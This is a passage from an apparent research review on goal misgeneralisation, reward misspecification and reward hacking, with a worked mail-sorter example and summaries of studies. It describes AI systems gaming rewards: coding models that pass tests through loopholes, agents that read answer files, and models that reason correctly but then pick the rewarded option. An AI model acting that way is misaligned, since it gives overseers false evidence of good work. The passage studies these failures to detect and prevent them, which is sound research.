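Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. The reward function was correct in every level, so there was no misspecification. Levels with the coin elsewhere had zero probability in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as separate routes to misalignment, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points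 out that a system can have both problems.

When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, rather than none, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in about half of those levels, so going for the coin earns roughly 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 more per training level on average, or 1% of the maximum reward.

Training doesn't have to cover every possible coin position. In another replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this idea into a training method that concentrates on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so the weight given to a rare situation depends on the size of the shortfall,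 not on how likely the situation is. Concentrating instead on the situations with the lowest scores can fail, because no program can score well in some of them.

### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, rewarding correct answers. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

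Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered 67% of the test questions correctly after ordinary training. After training on questions whose correct answer was always option A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy after the same training. But size alone did not prevent the drop, since Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

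Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. According to a language model judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of all test questions. A numerical check, which looked only for the right final number in the reasoning, gave 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but after ordinary training the two measures gave only 6% and 0%.

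The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Many recovered on the mathematics questions, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. A designer who checked only the mathematics questions could miss the remaining bias.

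Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how training can select between policies a model has already learned in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, with equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B.

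The construction is artificial because the researchers deliberately put the bad behaviour there. But their mathematical model also applies to policies that earn equal reward. If training only adjusts how often a model uses each of several fixed policies, the model eventually stops using those that earn less than the maximum reward. Among those that tie for the maximum, whichever starts out more common gains on the others. So when the specified utility ranks several policies equally, the model's behaviour before training can determine which one it favours.

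V doesn't constrain behaviour in environments of probability zero, but that behaviour isn't random, because what a model learns in training can spread well beyond it. OpenAI found that training a safe model to give wrong advice about car maintenance led to misaligned answers on other subjects. OpenAI later reported on its alignment blog that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the training distribution and made models harder to steer towards harm.

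### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic can reply that these programs have habits but no goals. The CoinRun agent may just move right and jump over things, and the language model may just choose A. As Hubinger and colleagues note, one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Even a bottle cap maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever a bottle cap does.

Some of the CoinRun results support the sceptic. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the position with the highest estimate. If the agent has a goal, the actor's moves and the critic's estimates give conflicting evidence about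 what it is.

Whether we describe a failure as incompetence or as pursuit of the wrong goal affects what we predict will happen as agents improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world. A better model makes the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but it also helps an agent with the wrong goal reach that goal.

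Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a policy's behaviour is more probable if it is seeking a goal or if it is following fixed responses to what it observes. In a small grid world, the test correctly classified paths to the wrong goal as goal-directed and random paths as not goal-directed. But the researchers generated these paths by rule, not from trained networks, and they concede that the calculation is intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not specify how low the reward has to be.

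A better test of whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or only a habit of moving right would be a level where it has to go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent with only the habit would get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching that end would take the detour. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to this test. They trained agents with cheese always in the top right corner, then moved the cheese. The agents still found their way to the corner through unfamiliar mazes, which they could not have done by always moving in one direction.

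Consistent choices between unfamiliar options are also evidence for a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted one score per object and predicted choices from the difference between scores. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required such consistency. After training on a second object, agents were still attracted to features of the first one they had learned to seek.

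These results make "goal" a useful description of the maze agents, but they don't show that the agents represent a goal internally. To show that, researchers would have to find the representation, change it, and see the agent plan its way to the new target. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B's preference for option A can be explained without an internal goal. On a single test prompt, the model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was in position A and never when it was in position B, as a simple habit of choosing A would predict. A goal would become the better explanation if the model took unfamiliar steps to get A chosen when it could not choose A directly.

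## What information would reveal the error?

An observer who is looking for a misspecification may have the agent's scores under Û, its behaviour, its internals, or cases that someone has judged by the true utility. The mail sorter whose designer counts deliveries shows how far each kind of access goes. The program it runs depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Program | Score under Û | True quality | Misrouted letters per 100 |
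|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | r1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | r2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | r3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 |

### Scores under the specified utility

When the designer extends the deadline from 6 to 8 seconds, the sorter's score on the designer's measure rises by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, but its true quality falls by 40%.

Collecting more scores would not reveal the error, because the designer calculates every score from Û, and the scores would be the same whatever the true utility U was. Because the agent is by construction the best scorer in its class, a high score is just as likely when Û is wrong as when it is right. A low score can indicate slow hardware or poor training, but not a wrong utility.

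A score that gives no reason for concern on its own can still raise suspicion in an observer who knows something else about the mail. For example, an observer who knows that only half of the letters have legible addresses can tell that a sorter that delivers 70 in 100 must be guessing.

### Behaviour

With a 6-second deadline, a designer who used the correct utility would also have chosen r2. Two utility functions are *observationally equivalent*, for a given program class and environment distribution, if they select the same program. An observer therefore couldn't learn which of the two functions the designer used by watching the 6-second sorter, no matter how long they watched. But the error remains in Û and takes effect if someone later allows more time.

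At 8 seconds the two functions select different programs, and the observer sees a sorter that guesses at illegible addresses. Perhaps its designer valued deliveries of any kind, or perhaps the designer wanted the sorter to reject illegible letters and it fails to recognise them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A designer might also use it to find U. For example, a designer who can't define good sorting could watch experienced clerks and work out what they value.

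Researchers already knew of two obstacles to inferring rewards from behaviour. One, which is harmless, is that doubling every reward or adding a constant leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The other is that different rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour in one environment, as Û and U do at 6 seconds. An observer can overcome this second obstacle by seeing what is optimal in enough other environments. Here, seeing which program the designer chooses at 8 seconds would be enough.

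### One policy, many explanations

Both of those obstacles concern agents that act optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a third obstacle appears without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer has to infer p and R from perfect knowledge of π and the environment, so further observation would add nothing.

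Without further assumptions, an agent's reward function can't be inferred from its policy. Some planner, meaning a mapping from reward functions to policies, will produce any given policy from any given reward function, since a planner may ignore the reward function and always return that policy. For example, if a clerk always rejects illegible letters, at least two explanations correctly predict everything the clerk will do. The clerk may think misrouting a letter is worse than rejecting it and act sensibly, or may want letters to go astray and always pick the action that serves this wish worst.

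Acting on the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Let D be the largest possible gap between the best and worst policies under a single reward function, and let R be the function that produces it. For any policy, the losses under R and −R add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. An observer who can't rule out either function therefore risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whichever policy they choose.

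The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Among the simplest pairs for any policy π, they find three that explain nothing:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
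- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces π in one short step. Describing π therefore takes hardly more code than describing the simplest pair. Building each of the three pairs from π takes only a few more lines, so no other pair can be much simpler than these. Negating the reward and making the planner undo the negation also takes little code. A person's real reward function and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple when each is paired with the planner it needs.

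Counting computing time as well as program length does not help, even with limited agents, because the planner that ignores its input takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the real pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations that build the three pairs are short, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Second, they argue without proof that the real pair is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. They reason that the real pair has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is, including why the irrelevant digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

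A search for simple explanations of a person's policy would need some reason to prefer the real planner and the real reward to the same pair with both signs reversed. One could argue that the search would come across the real pair, since the shortest description of the policy probably contains it, but it would still need a reason to choose that pair.

### What an assumption about the limit can do

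A limited agent's planner includes its limits, so a bad outcome may come from those limits or from the utility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blame the objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't establish. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

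Bounded optimality can serve as such an assumption. Suppose an observer knows the three mail procedures and assumes that the designer chose the best program for some utility function that gives a correctly routed letter 1, a rejected letter 0 and a misrouted letter an unknown value m. At 8 seconds, r2 is worth 0.5 and r3 is worth 0.5 + 0.2m. If the sorter runs r3, m must be at least 0. Anyone who knows that misrouting a letter is worse than rejecting it can conclude that the designer used the wrong utility. The observer can't learn anything more about the size of m from this behaviour, and at 4 or 6 seconds can't learn anything about m at all.

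This conclusion depends on assuming that training finds the best program. If training may stop up to η short of it, observing a sorter run r3 implies only that m is at least −5η. With η = 0.2, m could be −1, its true value, so the observer cannot tell a wrong utility from imperfect training. An observer who wrongly assumed perfect optimisation would be certain that the utility was wrong.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) makes the more flexible assumption that an agent's actions result from approximate planning with an unknown computational budget, and infers the reward and the budget together. In its example, an agent moves through a maze containing two goals with different rewards. No reward function makes all three of the agent's observed paths optimal, but an agent that looks only a limited number of positions ahead could have taken them. A short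 horizon is recognisable because it makes the agent miss the better goal only when that goal is far away.

This works if the agent belongs to the assumed family of planners. A more common method assumes that people make random mistakes, with worse actions less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that systematic mistakes then distort the inferred reward. They also consider explaining human biases as the best use of limited computation in an ancestral environment. Bounded optimality would then be the normative assumption for people too. They expect this approach to be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they consider false.

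### Internals

Reading an agent's program can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand beats hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Either motive explains the call, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

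If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. Under one explanation, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. Under the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the code settles the question only if the part labelled as a card estimate really is one.

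*Learning human preferences* uses the term "black-box" for knowledge of an agent's complete input-output behaviour. Someone who can also see how the parts of the program connect still has to work out what each part represents, and whether any of them represents a preference. This again takes assumptions that the code doesn't supply.

Inspecting the internals of the 6-second mail sorter would not reveal the error, because Û and U select identical programs. Even at 8 seconds, the program need not represent Û.

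A program that runs several procedures may contain more evidence of the error. If it runs r2 and then r3, Russell and Subramanian's architecture needs some record of which has the higher quality, so that it can act on that procedure's recommendation. A designer who uses Û ranks r3 above r2, while one who uses U ranks r2 above r3. An observer who finds r3 ranked higher has found a direct result of the error, but must still know that r3's guesses do harm to recognize it as an error. How well detectors find such traces in large trained networks is an empirical question.

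### Cases judged by the true utility

Only a comparison with U can show that an agent's behavior, or what its designer rewarded, is a mistake. A designer who can read Û may need only one comparison. Û gives a misrouted letter 1 and a rejected letter 0, and anyone who would rather have the letter rejected can see that this ranking is wrong. This comparison reveals the error even at 6 seconds, when the sorter misroutes nothing. Thinking of the right comparison is hard, because a utility function for a complicated task covers far too many histories to check one by one.

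An audit finds the relevant cases by looking at what the agent does. At 8 seconds, a designer who checks 14 random letters has a 96% chance of finding at least one in the wrong bin, but at 6 seconds the designer could check a million letters and find none.

A misrouted letter does not prove that another program would be better, because every sorter makes some mistakes. To show that the longer deadline has lowered the true quality from 0.5 to 0.3, the designer can audit a separate random sample at each deadline. Assume that the letters are independent, that the designer uses a two-sided test at 95% confidence, and that the test should detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of letters at each deadline is

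n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.61) / 0.2² ≈ 170

The numbers 0.25 and 0.61 are the variances of a single letter's true utility under r2 and r3, and 0.2 is the difference in quality. If every letter scored either 1 or 0, about 90 letters at each deadline would be enough. The penalty of −1 for a misrouted letter increases the variance, which nearly doubles the number of letters needed.

Putting the *same* letters through both procedures requires far fewer letters. The two differ only on the 20 letters in 100 that r3 misroutes, and r3 is worse every time. Six differences in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, and 39 letters give a better than 80% chance of finding six. All these sample sizes are small because the error is common. Ruling out a failure that affects one letter in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trials.

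### When the specified utility fits past cases

Designers can also learn Û from judged cases instead of writing it by hand. They fit a function to people's judgements and measure its average error on fresh examples from the same source. A low error can misleadingly suggest that Û is close to U. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low error on the training distribution is compatible with high regret after optimisation.

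The mail sorter shows how this can happen. Suppose the examples come from a sorter that runs r2 on 995 letters in every 1,000 and r3 on the other 5. On average, one letter in 1,000 then goes to the wrong bin. With so few examples of misrouting, the fitted function assigns a value of 1 to a misrouted letter instead of −1. It gets everything else right, so its average error is 0.002. But with 8 seconds available, r3 is the best program under this function. It misroutes 200 letters in every 1,000, which raises the average error to 0.4 and causes a regret of 0.2.

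The three-line argument that bounded regret earlier also gives a condition under which a low error is reassuring. Let ε be the average error on the examples. Suppose that no outcome is more than C_U times as common under l_U as it is among the examples, or more than C_Û times as common under l_Û. The average error under each program is then at most C_U·ε or C_Û·ε, and so

regret ≤ (C_U + C_Û) × ε

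In the example, C_U is about 1 and C_Û is 200, so the bound is 0.402, about twice the actual regret. To guarantee regret below 0.01, the designer would need an average error below 0.00005. If the examples contained no misrouted letters, C_Û would be infinite, and even an average error of zero would not guarantee any limit on the regret.

A designer can therefore trust a low error if the examples cover everything that the optimised agent might do. This is hard to know before seeing what the agent does. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), human feedback has the advantage that designers can keep refining the reward as the agent learns and its behaviour shifts. The mail sorter's designer would start judging r3's letters as soon as r3 came into use.

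### Varying the limit

An observer with judged cases at several levels of computation can check how the true quality of the agent's choices changes as computation increases. Failures would seem to come from the computation limit if they shrink and from the utility if they grow.

The second half of this rule has a simple proof. If a larger machine can run every program that the smaller one can, the best true quality it can achieve can't be lower. So if a designer always picks the best program for U, true quality will never fall as the machine improves. The mail sorter's true quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between 6 and 8 seconds, so its designer can't be maximising U.

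This proof applies only if the environments stay the same and the program at each setting is the best one under the designer's utility. A larger network that trained badly could also do worse than a small one. An agent whose internal reward made up for a short planning horizon could do worse too if the designer lengthened the horizon without changing that reward.

The first half of the rule is unreliable. The sorter's true quality rises from 0.2 to 0.5 between 4 and 6 seconds under the same wrong utility. More computation can even remove a failure caused by the utility, as when two extra seconds replaced the guesser (true quality 0.2) with the careful reader (0.8). A designer might blame the whole difference on slow hardware, but optimizing the correct utility at 6 seconds would have selected r2 and recovered half of that difference.

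A fall in true quality is strong evidence that the utility is wrong, but a rise is weak evidence either way. The observer must vary computation rather than the length of the run, because losses from imperfect optimisation can also grow over a long run, as in the worst cases of Tětek and colleagues.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the errors of language models change with model size and with the length of their reasoning. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

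error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. On coding tasks, for example, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. A test the code fails in all 30 runs has an error of 1, all bias². A test it fails in 15 of 30 has an error of 0.5, half bias² and half variance. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance as a share of the total error.

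Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were tested on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

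In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser that minimises a simple function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, which suggests they learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

These experiments are close to the test of varying the limit, but they mostly show what happens when the utility is right. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from the intended one. The second part is misspecification, and they believe their tasks had no meaningful amount of it. They worry that in other settings it would come to account for most of the error, as more capable models eliminate the rest. The mail sorter behaves this way, but their experiments don't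 test whether language models do.

Bias also doesn't always come from a wrong utility, or variance from a limit. If r3 always sends a particular illegible letter to the same wrong bin, its error under U is all bias. But a limit can cause systematic errors too. The sorter with the black-and-white camera rejects every letter under the correct utility because it can't see which ones have stickers. A wrong utility can also cause inconsistent errors, because the agent may choose at random between two actions that Û ranks equally and U does not.

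Repeated trials are still useful, because an observer who doesn't know U can measure how much the answers vary. Averaging several answers removes much of this variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. An error that remains after averaging is systematic, but finding its source takes further evidence.

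*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance is the wrong thing to measure. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, its errors are almost entirely "incoherent", but that share doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A broken model that always gives the same answer would also count as perfectly coherent.

The arithmetic of the coding measure supports this objection. If the code fails a test with probability q, bias² is q² and variance is q(1 − q), so the share of variance is 1 − q. A model that fails less often automatically looks less coherent. This complicates comparisons between models of different ability, though it doesn't explain the results within a single task, where longer and shorter attempts had similar scores. An observer looking for a wrong utility should instead track how the absolute size of the bias, measured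 against cases judged by U, changes as the agent gets more computation.

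## Can failures of stronger agents be predicted from weaker ones?

The mail sorter's designer could have predicted what would happen at 8 seconds, because a short table lists every procedure the machine can run. Nobody has such a table for a neural network, so to predict what a larger network will do with a wrong reward, a developer has to train smaller networks and extrapolate.

Experiments that vary model size or training time only approximate loosening the limit on a bounded-optimal agent. A larger network can run more programs, but training may not find the best one. Training a network for longer doesn't expand the set of programs it can run.

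### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the founding study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated environments: a road network, an epidemic in which the agent sets social-distancing rules, a diabetic patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents with the true reward.

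The wrong rewards fall into three types. A *misweighted* reward includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A reward with an *ontological* error uses the wrong concept to capture the designer's aim, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A reward with a *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Environment | Error in the reward | Type | True reward as the network grows |
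|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | misweighted | no fall |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | misweighted | sudden fall |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | wrong concept | sudden fall |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | wrong scope | sudden fall |
| Epidemic | harm to health penalised too little | misweighted | no fall |
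| Epidemic | political cost left out | wrong concept | sudden fall |
| Riverraid | smooth movement counts too little | misweighted | no fall |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | wrong concept | no fall |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | wrong concept | fall, but not sudden |

The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

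In the clearest case, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent sets the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to slow down, so the average speed goes up. But the average commute gets much longer, because the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

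An example with invented numbers shows how stopping the cars on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp cars stop and the other 18 travel at 23, the average is 18 × 23 / 20 = 20.7.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a *phase transition* and stress that it comes with little warning. A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent one. The two rewards were still positively correlated in the trained agents in every environment except the merging case.

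In the epidemic, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive-care use had visibly risen. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging, which the reward did not take into account. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. The true reward here measures what a poorer patient would have to pay, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, and by that measure the larger networks did worse. The decline was gradual, probably because a dose can rise a little at a time, unlike a car's choice of whether to merge.

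Three of the four rewards that caused no fall were misweighted. The fourth rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Even so, some agents exploited a bug that lets the plane survive without shooting by holding it still at the start of the level.

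Whether true reward falls also depends on which capability the experimenter varies. In Riverraid, when the reward gave smooth movement too little weight, true reward did not fall as the network grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained one agent for longer on the same reward, its true reward first rose and then fell.

They varied two other capabilities. In the traffic environment, they rounded the agent's accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. Smaller steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic environment, more random testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy. The rounding test is closest to the theory, since a fine grid contains every point of a coarse one if the coarse step is a whole multiple of the fine one. Its result suggests that the extra actions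 allowed policies with about the same proxy reward but lower true reward.

Because the researchers chose the errors, the five falls in nine cases can't be used to estimate how often wrong rewards do harm. There are also too few cases to rank the types of error, although the pattern is suggestive, with a fall in one of four misweighted rewards and three of four with the wrong concept.

### A curve for learned rewards

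*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found a much smoother pattern. The paper studied the reward models that developers train on human preferences. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the humans, and its scores, called *gold* scores, served as the true utility. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

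They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original one, using d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, closely follows

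R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other at d = e^(α/β − 1).

A developer can use the formula to locate the peak before reaching it. For best-of-n, R/d is a straight line in d, so two accurate measurements determine both constants. Suppose the gold score is 0.834 at n = 10 and 0.998 at n = 100. Then α is 1 and β is 0.25. The score peaks at 1 when n ≈ 147, and the predicted score at n = 60,000 is only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held.

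The constants also change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same for all sizes and β shrinks as the proxy grows, so researchers can predict the peak score for large reward models from small ones. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the loss to ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the gold score rise less than the proxy score but, if well-behaved, would never make it fall on its own. They attribute most of the decline, the β term, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

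The size of the optimised model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The study compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger agents do no more damage.

Later work supports the curve and adds to it. Some methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes the amount of data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as

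√min(log M, K)

so beyond a certain budget more optimisation brings no gain without more data. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law accounted for 97–99% of the variation in performance.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge three limits to these forecasts. KL divergence isn't comparable across methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. The gold model may not match what people want. The models in the study were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

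### Why one study finds jumps and the other a curve

The two studies mostly vary different things. Gao and colleagues increase the optimisation pressure on a model whose abilities are fixed. This pressure is a soft limit, as in Goldilocks' law, and increasing it gradually moves probability from some answers to others, as from r2 to r3 in the mail sorter. Network size is closer to a hard limit, like the mail sorter's deadline. The sorter's true quality falls from 0.5 with a deadline of 6.9 seconds to 0.3 with 7.1 seconds, and its results at shorter deadlines give no sign of the drop.

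Averaging over many prompts also smooths a language model's curve. Even if its answer to each prompt changed abruptly, the changes would come at different points, so the average would move gradually. In the merging environment, one decision affects the whole score, so the score can change abruptly.

The studies agree where their methods overlap. Pan and colleagues increased the pressure on a network of fixed size by training the Riverraid agent for longer, and its true reward rose and then fell, much as a gold score does. Sudden changes therefore don't show that prediction is impossible, but a smooth curve under growing pressure doesn't assure us that a larger network will behave the same way. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough, and they propose also using detectors for unusual behaviour.

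### Does hacking increase with scale?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". They argue that a reward compresses many human aims into one number, and that a stronger optimiser finds more bad behaviour that scores as highly as good behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, decline to infer any general effect of scale. They argue that comparing hacking rates across models doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of training, prompts, architecture and choice of tasks.

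The best evidence for a scale effect comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. At the end of training, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time, the 7-billion model 48% and the 14-billion model 65%. With only three sizes and a wide gap between the first two, the data can't show whether the rise is sudden, though Beigi and colleagues describe it as a threshold.

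Other results show that size alone doesn't determine the rate. Ulurmak and Kurban cite *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as reading a file that contains the answers. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both have 671 billion parameters and the same pretraining, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differs in other ways, so Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

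| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, while the other took one in more than a tenth of cases. A forecast based on capability alone would have missed this difference.

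In some settings, stronger models hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can earn reward by claiming without proof that a statement is true, or by producing a certificate that a program can check. Models that are better at producing certificates bluff less. The paper contrasts this finding with the result of Pan and colleagues.

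Extra time had both effects on the mail sorter. It allowed r3's wrong guesses, but it also replaced the fast guesser with the slow, careful reader. More capability makes both cheating and honest work easier, and the effect on hacking depends on which becomes worthwhile sooner. In the merging environment, even the smallest networks could merge, so only the exploit was left to discover, whereas in *SpecBench* the honest solution was the hard part.

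If this is right, the same model should hack more on harder tasks. Thaman tested this by making the tasks harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two models that started at zero are too small to be conclusive individually. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), hacking also rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the games. *SpecBench* found a larger gap between visible and hidden scores on longer programs. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

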